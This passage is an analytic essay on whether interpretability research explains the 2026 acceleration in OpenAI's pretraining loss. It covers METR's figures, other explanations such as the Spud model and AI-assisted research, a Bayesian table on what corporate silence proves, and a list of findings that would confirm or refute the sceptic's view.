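Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A year of progress raised the typical probability of the correct token by about 2% at the old rate, and raises it by about 17% at the new one. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet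 mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), on the Swedish site Techkoll.

An interpretability breakthrough could produce a bend like this, but so could many other things. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which is needed to calculate a compute-equivalent gain. Without that, a reader can't tell whether the bend came from a better method or from more training compute.

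The test text also came from OpenAI's own code. Raschka gives choosing how much code to train on as an example of ordinary pretraining work, and a model trained on more code would probably improve more on this test than on other text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, raises the possibility that OpenAI didn't correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though the blog's author doubts this.

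The most specific public explanation comes from gw, a LessWrong commenter, in *gw's Shortform* (2026). gw points out that the bend coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and used spare compute to train several larger models in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR for not discussing it.

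This explanation works without interpretability but doesn't rule it out, because "two years of research" could include almost anything. It does show that ordinary causes are enough to explain the bend.

Anthropic's progress points to another ordinary cause, the use of AI to do research. METR studied the company from inside and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's view that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing research. Techkoll adds that Anthropic's pretraining loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, though less clearly than OpenAI's. When two rivals speed up in the same year, a shared cause, such as AI research assistants, is more likely than a secret only one of them has.

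The loss record would also miss many of the gains that supporters expect. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open reasoning models with equal perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models. McGrath expects interpretability to help mostly after pretraining. If he is right, even a perfect record of pretraining loss would tell us little about whether interpretability has helped.

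### How much silence proves

The loss record leaves the sceptic relying mainly on the fact that no leading developer has announced that interpretability made its best model more capable. How strongly this counts against a gain depends on how likely a gain would have been to become public, as with the commenter who had heard of none.

Suppose two readers both initially think there is a 20% chance that interpretability has made some leading model more capable. One expects companies to hide such a gain, and thinks there is only a 10% chance that the public would have heard of it. The other expects engineers to publish or talk, and puts that chance at 70%. Both are certain that the public would have heard of no gain if there were none.

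| | Expects secrecy | Expects openness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a gain, before considering silence | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of silence if there is a gain | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of a gain, given silence | 18% | 7% |
| Chance after also considering the loss record | 21% | 8% |

Silence barely changes the estimate of the reader who expects secrecy, but it cuts the other reader's estimate by almost two thirds. For the last row, both readers assume that OpenAI's acceleration had a 35% chance of happening if the gain exists and a 30% chance if it doesn't, which multiplies the odds of a gain by 35/30, or about 1.17. The two chances are close because ordinary causes explain the acceleration well, so the record shifts each estimate by a few points at most.

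The large American companies are more secretive, which is closer to what the first reader expects. Pachocki wrote that publishing the loss figures "took some consideration", because they show competitors where OpenAI stands. Kaplan agrees that companies rarely share this kind of data. METR had deep access to Anthropic's records, but its published report leaves out some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions. Companies that hesitate to reveal how well their models predict text will be more reluctant to reveal how they improved them.

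A company's silence about gains from interpretability is stronger evidence that there were none if the company would normally report them. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish detailed accounts of new designs, so their engineers would probably have mentioned an interpretability tool that led them to one. Goodfire sells interpretability and has a strong reason to announce that it has improved a leading model, unless a contract with the customer forbids it. It has announced no such improvement, which is better evidence than OpenAI's silence that there was none, at least from Goodfire's own tools.

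An audit would be far more informative than waiting more years. Suppose an outside evaluator examines the internal research records of every leading company, would recognise 90% of the gains that came from interpretability, and is free to report them. If the evaluator finds none, the reader who expects secrecy should lower their probability from 18% to about 2%.

### Findings that would change the answer

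Any of the following would refute the sceptic's claim, provided that the dates and notes show the finding came first.

- A leading developer trains its best model's architecture twice at several sizes, with and without a component that researchers designed after tracing a circuit. The component is worth at least 10% more compute at every size, and the released model contains it.
- Engineers use features or probes to choose pretraining data for a leading model. The company's usual data filter, with equal tuning, needs at least 10% more compute to reach the same scores.
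- Researchers looking inside a leading model find a fault that the company's tests had missed through several releases. Fixing it raises scores across a wide range of tasks, and further ordinary training does not.
- OpenAI explains its 2026 acceleration and attributes a measured part of it to a named interpretability result, with the comparison runs to support this.

Other results would support the sceptic, although no single one could prove that a gain has never happened.

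- OpenAI or Anthropic publishes a breakdown of its efficiency gains since 2022, with the origin of each, and none of the important ones comes from interpretability.
- A developer retrains a large hybrid without the short convolutions that copy a previous-token head, and loses nothing.
- A company gives an interpretability team a year, a large compute budget and the explicit goal of improving its next model. Ordinary experiments with the same budget do as well or better.
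- A randomised trial with enough teams to detect a 5-point difference finds none, and a longer trial gets the same result.
- Reward models trained on the same labels match Goodfire's feature rewards at the same total cost, and its data forecasts do no better than a language model that simply reads the data.
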